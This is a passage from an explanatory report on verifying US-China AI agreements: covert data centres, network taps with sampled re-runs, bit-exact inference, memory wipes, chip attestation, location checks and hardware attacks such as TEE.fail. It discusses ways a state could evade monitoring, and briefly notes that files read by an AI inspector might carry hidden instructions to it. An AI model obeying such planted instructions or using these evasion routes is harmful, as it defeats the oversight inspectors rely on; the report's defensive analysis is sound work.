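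A cheat could also spread the chips over many sites, each too small to attract attention. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could do this to avoid registration and monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists possible responses: limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though a competent state might disguise these. Epoch AI's *how far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year and could technically work at the frontier, but that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough computing this decade. This is only partly reassuring, because the forecast is about volunteers and companies pooling their machines, and a government could buy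 the chips itself.

### People who know about a violation

A hidden data centre has builders, suppliers and staff, any of whom might report it. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects, and neither requires new technology. An agreement could offer whistleblowers secure ways to report, asylum for themselves and their families, and financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

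Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to do with staff at chemical plants. That convention also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. Treaties from SALT I to New START provide a precedent for using national intelligence. They allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and sensors and forbade interference with this monitoring.

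It is hard to estimate how well these methods would work for AI. A government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little. A state that learned of a site from a spy might be unable to prove its existence to others without exposing the spy. The number of people worth watching is manageable, since Scher estimates that tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and a project run mostly by AI would have far fewer potential witnesses. Lie detectors don't solve the problem either, because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, even though the CIA and NSA require them for all staff.

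Research is even harder to police than training because it needs so little equipment. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Proving that an idea works in a large model takes many more chips, so inspectors would have a better chance of detecting that work. Scher also expects that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level by deterring law-abiding researchers and investors, but calls that figure speculative.

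An agreement that limited only computing would leave developers free to get more out of each chip, so Scher examines how governments might verify a ban on certain research as well. The result is a catalogue of 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk groups; intelligence searches for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public insistence by leaders on compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
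| Declared organisations (12) | Code review by AI; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed assurances from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in AI models; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods; monitoring of what AI models read and write; review of training data; monitoring for banned experiments; running only approved models |
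| Spread of dangerous technology (3) | Preventing AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting algorithms and data |

Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all of those in the last group, reduce the risk of violations without verifying anything in the usual sense. Scher ranks the mechanisms informally within each group and identifies four that governments could introduce without much difficulty: whistleblower programmes, interviews, traditional intelligence and signed assurances from employees. The assurances would do little against a competent opponent. Most of the mechanisms for declared chips need substantial research before they could be used.

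One of those unfinished mechanisms, inspecting the training code on large clusters for undeclared methods, would make small secret laboratories less useful. A laboratory with a few dozen hidden chips might discover a better way to train models, but it would need a large cluster to exploit the discovery fully. Under inspection, it would have to either reveal the discovery or use only its own chips. AI could do most of the reviewing, with people seeing only suspicious cases, but it would have to resist attempts to trick it, and inspectors would need proof that the code they reviewed was the code that ran.

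### Agreements that this regime could support

A complete shutdown of large AI data centres would be the easiest agreement to verify. Inspectors could confirm it at every declared site with power meters, seals and visits, without learning anyone's secrets. Verifying a cap on the number of AI chips, or a ban on building new data centres, requires little more than the registry, the counts and the tracking of new chips. Hidden chips remain the main weakness in all these cases, and about a million could be missing from the records on the first day of an agreement.

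A halt to development that lets existing services continue is harder to verify, because the chips running those services could also be used for training. The draft by Scher and colleagues proposes such a halt, and allows services to continue partly to give countries a reason to join. With limits on links between pods and inspectors stationed on site, governments could probably detect or prevent the largest conventional training runs at declared sites. Enforcing a training limit of 10²⁴ operations would require much smaller pods or far more intrusive inspection, and reinforcement learning might go undetected with either measure. Governments could start verifying a ban on research through interviews and whistleblowers, but they would have to accept that they might miss small projects.

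Compliance with rules on use mostly cannot be verified today. To confirm that a data centre runs only approved models, inspectors would have to either examine its weights and code directly, which states are unlikely to allow, or tap its network and re-run samples of its computations, using methods that are still in development.

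## Monitoring data centres with added devices and re-run samples

An inspector who can't trust a chip to report what it computed can record what goes in and out of the machine and later repeat some of the work. Many researchers want to build this kind of system first, because governments could add it to existing data centres and neither side would need to trust the other's chips. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth, and to take weeks or months to deploy. That schedule is too short to wait for new chips, so the design uses optical fibre, simple circuits and ordinary servers.

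### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request travels over a cable to a pod of a few hundred AI chips that together hold the model, and the answer comes back the same way. Inspectors have checked that this cable is the pod's only outside connection. A network tap on the cable copies everything that passes, including other customers' requests, file transfers and the operators' own commands.

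The tap divides the stream into groups of packets, hashes each group and sends out the hashes, without sorting the traffic. Cankaya wants the tap's logic built permanently into its circuits, so that there is no software to hack. The tap sends no timestamps, because someone could hide a message in their last digits. Instead, both sides record when the hashes arrive.

The prover must be sure that the tap sends out only hashes. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of the tap's output, which it checks against hashes calculated from its own record of the traffic. A dishonest tap could still hide a signal in the timing or colour of its light, so the prover converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it as new light at times it chooses. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's equipment, which checks that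 the prover has not altered the hashes. Both sides can inspect the splitters under a microscope.

The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of claims about what each stretch of hashes represents. One entry might say that a certain few hundred hashes contain the answer about the contract. Months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the contract is among them. The check then has six steps:

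1. The verifier sends its choice into the auditing environment over a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entry and the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. Several separate computers hash the traffic again, compare the result with the stored hashes and reassemble the request and the answer.
4. Each computer has the declared model process the request again and compares the result with the recorded answer.
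5. Each computer screens the work for violations, for instance by checking that the model is on the approved list.
6. If all the computers reach the same verdict, it leaves through splitters and a converter like those that carried the hashes.

If nothing is wrong, the verdict can be as short as the list of hashes the verifier chose. The verifier never sees the contract, the answer or the model's weights. If a re-run gives a different answer, or the computers produce different verdicts, the parties have to investigate.

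A state could still run hidden work on a pod under this system, but it would struggle to get the results out. Everything that leaves through the cable has to match a re-run, so the results would have to bypass the tap, for example by radio or through the power line, or be disguised within legitimate traffic. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years to leave the pod, but the same leak could carry almost 60 tokens of text a second, or five million a day. The design is therefore much better at stopping a state from taking a secretly trained model elsewhere than at stopping it from using that model inside the pod.

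Training is harder to monitor because a large run spreads across many pods that constantly exchange data. Inspectors could treat the whole cluster as one unit and tap only its outer connections. Otherwise they would need to tap the fast internal links, which carry so much traffic that the taps could probably record only random samples.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records is false. A record picked at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* picks are all honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

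*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The verifier can also use the formula in reverse. After *n* checks without a failure, it can calculate the largest *p* that would still have had a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean result. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. Cankaya tabulates the results:

| Checks | If all are clean, upper limit on false records (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a prover that falsifies 1% | Chance of catching a prover that falsifies 0.1% |
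|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 100% | 99.995% |

A small percentage can still be a lot of computing. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1 per cent of that work were false, that would be 17 million requests a day, or 200 chips working full time. Two hundred H100s running at between a fifth and a half of their top speed would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in two to five months. The verifier would need about 37,000 clean checks to rule out hidden work equal to even 16 H100s, the number the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored.

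Regular checks make the verifier more likely to catch cheating over time. If a prover falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records and the verifier makes 300 checks a day, the verifier has only a 26 per cent chance of catching it on the first day, but a 95 per cent chance within ten days.

However, random sampling hardly ever finds rare events. If 1,700 of the 17 billion daily requests sought help with a biological weapon, 3,000 checks would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including one. Cankaya calls the use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system able to detect it would detect the others too. That is true of the evidence the system captures, but sampling catches such misuse only if it happens on a large scale. The prover's own company would have to screen all its traffic to find isolated cases.

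The formula assumes that every record is in the pool, so clean checks, however many there are, provide no information about a cable without a tap. The prover must also commit to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to check, and must be unable to predict that choice.

The formula also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If the software detects only half of the false records it checks, the verifier needs twice as many checks for the same assurance. Finally, the formula treats all records equally, however much computing each represents. If a few records represent most of the computing, a cheat could hide a large job in one of them, so the verifier should pick records with probability proportional to the computing they represent.

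### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running a prompt often fails to reproduce the original answer, even when nobody has cheated. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers.

The differences arise because chips round their results and do not always add numbers in the same order. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds down to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

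DiFR tolerates small differences and checks for suspicious ones. Karvonen and colleagues designed it for customers who want to know whether a cloud company is running the model it advertises. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier uses the provider's random seed, both get the same random numbers, and only rounding or cheating can make their choices differ. The verifier can feed the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating it. DiFR then measures how far the total for each of the provider's tokens falls below the total for the verifier's own choice, and averages the gap over many tokens.

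In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three alternatives. After 300 tokens, DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits. A variant that also compares compressed samples of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. DiFR was less effective when honest providers might be using either of two kinds of chip, and with one model it was then poor at detecting a small increase in the randomness setting.

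That is good enough for a customer, but the remaining 2 per cent would be a problem between two rival states, because a prover that can choose between several acceptable tokens can hide information in its choices and blame a mismatch on rounding. Statistical methods can limit how much information leaks this way but cannot stop it completely.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of the apparent randomness is avoidable. The chip's circuits fix the order of addition in the smallest sums, and software fixes it in the larger ones. The order the software sets depends on its version and on the size of the job, including how many requests the chip processes together (the batch size). The order is truly random only when the software uses "atomic" additions, which add each partial result to the total as soon as it is ready. Most modern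 inference software no longer uses them.

Cankaya ran several families of models on rented Nvidia chips with standard software. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of work between chips stayed the same, except with some models whose weights were compressed to integers. Cankaya traced these exceptions to atomic additions in the code that unpacks the weights, and switching to different unpacking code solved the problem for one of the models. Two A100s from different cloud companies also gave identical results. Adding other requests to a batch usually changed the result for the original request, but the content of those other requests never did.

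The prover therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the division of work, the software versions and the batch size for an exact re-run. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one number per step. Some developers have instead written software whose results don't depend on the batch size. An early version reduced output by about 20 per cent, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its V4 models.

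The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips. It was tested with a 4,000-token text on one attention block (a part of the model that relates tokens to one another) of a small model, Qwen3-4B. All 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip. A state could therefore run its checks on processors it had made itself.

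These checks would take fairly little computing power. Cankaya's example checks 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Re-running them takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which about three server processors could do in a day. Imitating the rounding would multiply this by at least ten, so the verifier would need about 30 processors. Ruling out 16 hidden H100s would take 37,000 checks, which would need about 350 processors.

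Exact re-runs also make rounding useful as evidence. If a prover secretly adds its own requests to a customer's batch, the rounding can change. If it does, a re-run with the declared batch size will fail. But Cankaya found that for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size no longer affected the results when the model was reading a prompt. The average prompt in the usage data Cankaya cites is about 5,400 tokens, so extra prompts could often go unnoticed at that stage. When the model was writing an answer, longer texts made the batch size easier to detect. DeepSeek's software hides the batch size altogether, and Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that reveals it.

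Cankaya tested only inference, and only on Nvidia chips. Training software still uses atomic additions in places, although alternatives exist and frontier developers already tend to prefer them. Most of the leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The imitation program does not yet cover these models, although re-runs of several of them on real chips matched exactly. The same work would have to be done from the beginning for China's own AI chips, because the program depends on detailed measurements of how each type of chip rounds numbers.

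### Where to open the records

Two parts of the verifier's equipment handle the prover's secrets. The taps only hash them, while the auditing environment has to read them and re-run the prover's computations. This environment could be inside each of the prover's data centres, or in a separate, neutral data centre that both sides guard and inspect together.

Cankaya prefers to put it inside the prover's data centres, so that no secret has to leave the site, even encrypted. Each site would have at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, because a flaw common to all three would defeat the comparison. All three would receive the same inputs, and nothing would leave until their outputs matched.

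The three groups are necessary because two rivals probably can't agree on one computer that both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, a change that even an electron microscope can hardly detect. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

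Each party needs fast AI chips for the re-runs, and these are too complex to secure fully. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer gives the fast chips the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, then compares their answer with the claimed one. A compromised chip can't fake a match without the claimed answer, so the party has to secure only the simple computer.

Requiring a unanimous verdict protects secrets better than it exposes cheating. If the verifier's computer outputs a piece of the prover's code, the other outputs won't match and nothing is released. But a prover can also block an incriminating verdict by making its own computer give a different one, though this would trigger an investigation. A dishonest verifier can pass one bit of information to the outside with each deliberate fault, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

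With a single neutral data centre, the two governments would have fewer buildings to guard and could concentrate their best guards and equipment in one place. The auditing computers might fill only three server racks, but without a neutral site, every monitored site would need its own set, with its own guards and power supply. A leak at any of them could expose secrets, and Cankaya warns that leaks of even a few bits could matter.

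The disadvantage is that the prover would have to send out samples of its customers' data and the weights of its models. Encryption would protect them in transit, but the auditing computers would have to decrypt them to repeat the work. One successful break-in could expose the secrets of every company under inspection. The two governments would also have to find a location where neither could seize the building. A state with valuable models would therefore probably find auditing inside its own data centres easier to accept, at least while an agreement covers only a few large sites. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make both kinds of auditing environment unnecessary.

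### How much of this exists

Accounts of how close the system is to completion differ widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed US-China agreement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the project's own assessment lists much of the core work as not started or not on track. That work includes physical inspection, protection against leaks, and large-scale monitoring. Both can be true if the estimate assumes money and staff the work does not yet have.

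| Part | Most advanced version so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps in stock exchanges and telephone networks | A tap that hashes traffic and that both sides trust |
| Traffic sanitisers | A reprogrammed commercial switch | A version with no software to hack |
| Exact re-runs | Inference on Nvidia chips | Training, and other makers' chips |
| Auditing environment | Simpler devices for nuclear inspections | Any complete prototype for AI |
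| Memory wipes | A Raspberry Pi, and speed tests on an H200 server | Disks, and wiping a whole cluster at once |
| Power sensors with compute accounting | Published calculations | Tests on a working cluster |
| AI inspectors | Small demonstrations | Resistance to deliberate deception |

No capable team has tried to attack the complete system, because nobody has built it. Cankaya published the design partly so that critics could find its flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

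Taps are the most mature part of this approach. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic, and about 100 US telecoms companies have similar equipment for court-ordered wiretaps. Researchers have designed circuits that hash data at high speed, although Cankaya knows of no product that uses them in a tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (Cankaya et al., 2026) describes a complete device with hashing that both sides can check, but so far it is only a design.

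Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of what the centre cost to build. The estimate assumes that total traffic is at most a hundred times the traffic from customers' requests and answers, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic as an open question. Taps on the internal links are harder because a splitter diverts some of the light, and it is not yet clear whether the fastest links would still work with the light that remains. Amodo Design, an engineering company that has compared tap technologies for signal loss, reliability and delay, is investigating this.

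A traffic sanitiser sits beside the tap and removes places where a prover could hide data in ordinary traffic, such as unused packet header fields or the gaps between packets. The best one Cankaya knows of is NetWarden, which researchers at Rice University built from a programmable switch. A treaty would probably need a sanitiser with its logic fixed in the circuit, and nobody has made one. Leaks that bypass the cable require other defences, including shielding, jamming and power-line filters. Existing products are poorly suited because their makers aim for almost no leakage and assemble them largely by hand, in small numbers.

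A cap on the speed of the cable would reduce the traffic the tap has to process. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes such caps as simpler than taps, and reports experiments on AI chips in which limited bandwidth hampered training much more than inference. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 proposal for caps rested on calculations alone, and these experiments now support its basic idea. Amodo Design has built a prototype that applies a cap to each tray of chips.

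A memory wipe erases any hidden work stored in a machine. The verifier sends a seed, which the machine uses to generate enough numbers to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for the reply. A machine that has kept anything else in memory will be missing some of the numbers.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how to stop the machine from recalculating a missing number on demand. Each number depends on a chain of earlier ones, so recalculating it takes at least 65,536 steps, and the test processor could manage only about 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed. But in one calculation, the machine had to generate about 2,000 times as many numbers as its memory could hold, and filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into sections made the process much faster.

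Amodo Design first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, along with its attached disk. From tests on an H200 server, it then estimated that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes without the disks and about 24 hours with them. Wiping the tray without its disks is not much use by itself, since a cheat could move the hidden data to disk. Amodo Design is considering data centres that keep the disks apart from the chips.

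One millisecond is also long enough to fetch a number from a neighbouring machine. Inspectors would therefore have to disconnect each machine during the wipe or wipe all of them at the same time. Cankaya notes that inspectors with a precise enough clock could tell whether a reply came from the machine's own memory, which takes around a tenth of a microsecond to read, or from another server, which takes one or two microseconds. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated this.

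Compute accounting compares the work in the records with the work the chips could have done, and any large gap needs an explanation. Re-runs show how many operations the declared work took, and power sensors show when the chips were busy. Cankaya reports that other researchers are developing the method but have not yet published it. The best available evidence is the calculation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in which a power meter combined with re-runs could not rule out hidden work equal to 5.9 per cent of a machine's capacity. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, that is the output of nearly 12,000. Accounting this accurate would catch a prover that diverted a third of its chips, but not one that diverted a twentieth.

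AI inspectors would handle rules that require judgement, such as a ban on using AI for fraud. Cankaya describes a few early examples. Hausenloy and Li used Anthropic's Claude to build an inspector that reads measurements such as power, memory use and temperature, and judges whether a machine is training a model or running one. In a system called Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits what it can leak. Its designers acknowledge that the files might contain hidden instructions to the inspector.

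A prover could also fill its records with lawful work that looks suspicious, so that an AI inspector raises too many false alarms for the verifier to keep taking them seriously. But as long as the prover has to keep its records, the verifier can screen them again years later with better software, and a prover that cheats now has to guess what that software will be able to detect.

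## Security functions built into or beside AI chips

Network taps record what enters and leaves a machine, and the verifier must infer what happened inside from that record. An AI chip handles every instruction and weight itself, so a chip that reported reliably on its own work would give the verifier a far more direct view. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, suggests that such reports could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method. It also warns of severe security problems, because the reports can be trusted only if neither the chip's maker nor its holder has tampered with it.

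### How a chip signs a statement

These security functions depend on a device key, a secret number that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone can check a signature with a matching public number without learning the key. The manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the public number belongs to a genuine chip.

Secure boot controls what the chip loads when it starts. A small program that can't be changed after manufacture checks the maker's signature on the first layer of firmware and stops the startup if the signature is wrong. Each layer then checks the next in the same way. An operator therefore can't swap in firmware that reports false information without finding a flaw in one of the layers.

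The chip also hashes its firmware and settings. These hashes are called measurements, and the signed version is called an attestation. The attestation shows what the chip loaded, but an operator could still read or change the data while the program runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that by encrypting data outside the chip and blocking the operator's software from the protected program's memory.

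Nvidia describes the procedure for Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that it made generally available in 2026. A program on the customer's server collects measurements signed by each chip. Nvidia's servers compare them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and return a pass or a fail. The service repeats this check daily or on request. A foreign government that used the service would have to trust Nvidia to report the result correctly, in addition to trusting its chips.

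| Nvidia chips | Confidential computing | Signed checks in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | No | No |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia's Hopper chips can sign statements, but its Fleet Intelligence software only monitors measurements such as the chips' temperature and power use. The server processors that work alongside AI chips have their own forms of confidential computing, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. An agreement would need equivalent functions in AI chips from every other maker, including Chinese companies.

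### Certifying a training run or a test

Baker and colleagues call the signed record of a job a workload certificate. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A certificate for that run could work as follows:

1. Each chip starts with approved firmware and signs a statement naming the training program.
2. The program hashes the starting weights and the training data.
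3. While it runs, it counts the training steps and notes which other chips it exchanged data with.
4. At the end it hashes the finished weights, and the chip signs the whole record.

A verifier can trace a model back to its random initial weights, adding up the operations along the way, if the starting weights in each certificate match the final weights in the previous one. To rule out other work on the same chips, the verifier would also need certificates for the rest of the chips' time, including idle hours.

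A signature shows that a particular piece of code ran, but not what the code does, and the prover who wrote it may have disguised a training run as something else. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to establish, given trustworthy system software, what a job's code does and where the model and data sit in memory, even if the programmer has tried to obscure both.

Evaluations are easier because they are short and the two sides can write the test program together. The prover loads its weights and the verifier loads its questions, both encrypted so that only the approved program can read them, and the program outputs only the score. Scher and Thiergart would confirm that the right model is being tested by checking that the code and weights match those used in training or deployment. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated a similar exchange with Anthropic and the UK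 AI Security Institute. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluation is young, so even an authentic score may be weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

Neither kind of certificate reveals a hidden data centre. To address this gap, Baker and colleagues suggest "compliance-locked" chips, which would resist tampering and would not work outside the rules wherever they were, though chips already in service were not built this way.

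### Measuring where a chip is

A server at a known location can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a one-time number and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* the speed, the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 800 kilometres through fibre, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals 50% faster than fibre and would extend the limit to 600 kilometres.

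An operator can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it arrive sooner, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but never nearer. Even without deliberate delay, a chip may appear too far away because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Each reply time sets a maximum distance from one server, so using several servers in different places narrows the area where the chip could be.

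These checks assume that the key has stayed in the chip. If an operator extracts it, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign the replies while the chip works in Shenzhen, and the response times will be consistent with a chip in Singapore. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security problem for location checks. Whoever has the key can also sign a workload certificate for work that never took place. A stolen chip key compromises only that chip, but a thief with the manufacturer's signing key could make any number of fake chips appear genuine.

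### American rules for exported chips

The United States wants location checks to stop smuggling, mainly to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track exported chips. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted a chip (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman objects that operators could move anything incriminating off the site before inspectors arrived, unless the inspections came at random or at very short notice.

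The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100s.

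*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

Nvidia has started work on location verification before the law requires it. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated software that uses signal delay to indicate which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, which supplies records for Commerce Department audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc,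 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

Nvidia gave no start date for its location verification. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. To reach that accuracy over fibre, the server has to account for all but about a third of a millisecond of delay.

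Location accuracy of twenty miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is mostly what export control needs. It is less useful to an inspector who suspects that chips have moved from a declared data centre to a hidden one across town. The customer also has to install the software, which a smuggler won't do. According to Tom's Hardware, the software only monitors chips, so Nvidia couldn't use it to switch off a smuggled one. If a declared chip stops replying, inspectors learn that something is wrong but not where the chip has gone, and undeclared chips never had to reply in the first place.

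### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who opens the server than against someone who attacks through software. In autumn 2025, university researchers in Europe and the United States published three attacks that used a small circuit board placed between a server processor and its memory. To keep memory fast, these processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same text every time, and the researchers exploited this repetition.

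| Attack | Cost of equipment | What it compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD processors with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | The key that signs statements on an Intel processor with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The same kind of key on newer Intel processors with DDR5 memory, and private keys inside a protected program on AMD's |

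TEE.fail matters most here because it also affected Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on a secure server processor working with the AI chip. With that processor's key, the researchers could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one without extracting a key from the AI chip.

The attacks require access to the hardware and control of the operating system, and a data centre's operator has both. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. If a university team can forge a statement with $1,000 of equipment, a state under inspection in its own data centres can too.

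Seals and cameras would make it riskier for the prover to take a key from a chip, since somebody has to open the server. But the prover only has to take a key once, and could do so before the inspectors arrive. Provers have held the chips in today's data centres for months or years, so an agreement that relied on those chips' existing keys would have to assume that some had already been copied.

Harack thinks confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started" and good enough for work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. A regulator could use it to check a company's training data, or a customer could use it to confirm which model is answering. But its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by great powers, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For state secrets, Harack would combine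 commitments with the neutral data centre that both sides guard.

This distinction is sensible, but frontier models may not stay in the commercial category. A government that sees a model as a source of military advantage will treat the weights as a state secret even if a private company trained the model, and a US-China agreement would most need to cover those models. For the next few years, confidential computing looks more useful for domestic regulation and agreements between allies than for a US-China agreement.

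### A secure processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are meant to provide the benefits of on-chip reporting without requiring trust in the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple set out the idea in 2024 and developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The design has four parts.

The **secure processor** is a small, separate processor that sits beside the AI chip and checks whether the chip's work follows the rules. It does far less than the AI chip, so it can be far simpler, which gives both sides of an agreement a better chance of examining it thoroughly. Its designers want the whole system to be open source.

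**Control over the chip.** The processor must be able to monitor the AI chip and, for some rules, stop it. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, that it could save snapshots of the chip's memory for the verifier to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. The more of the chip's activity the processor can monitor, the more harm someone could do by taking it over.

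**The update process.** The design is called flexible because its rules can change after installation. Governments might agree to lower the training limit, or researchers might find a flaw in the checking software. If one government could issue updates alone, it could use them to spy on the other's chips or shut them down. Requiring both governments to sign each update prevents this, but it also lets either one block an urgent repair. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest requiring several parties to approve any action that enforces a rule.

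**The enclosure.** A protective case surrounds both processors and disables the chip if it detects tampering.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version of a FlexHEG could be designed and tested within two years, then fitted to existing chips. Baker and colleagues were more cautious, saying the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. Progress since then has been slow, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated FlexHEGs as needing research. Amodo Design has a prototype that caps the bandwidth of a tray of chips. It limits communication, as a FlexHEG would, but doesn't check what the chips compute.

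### Hidden flaws in the other side's chips

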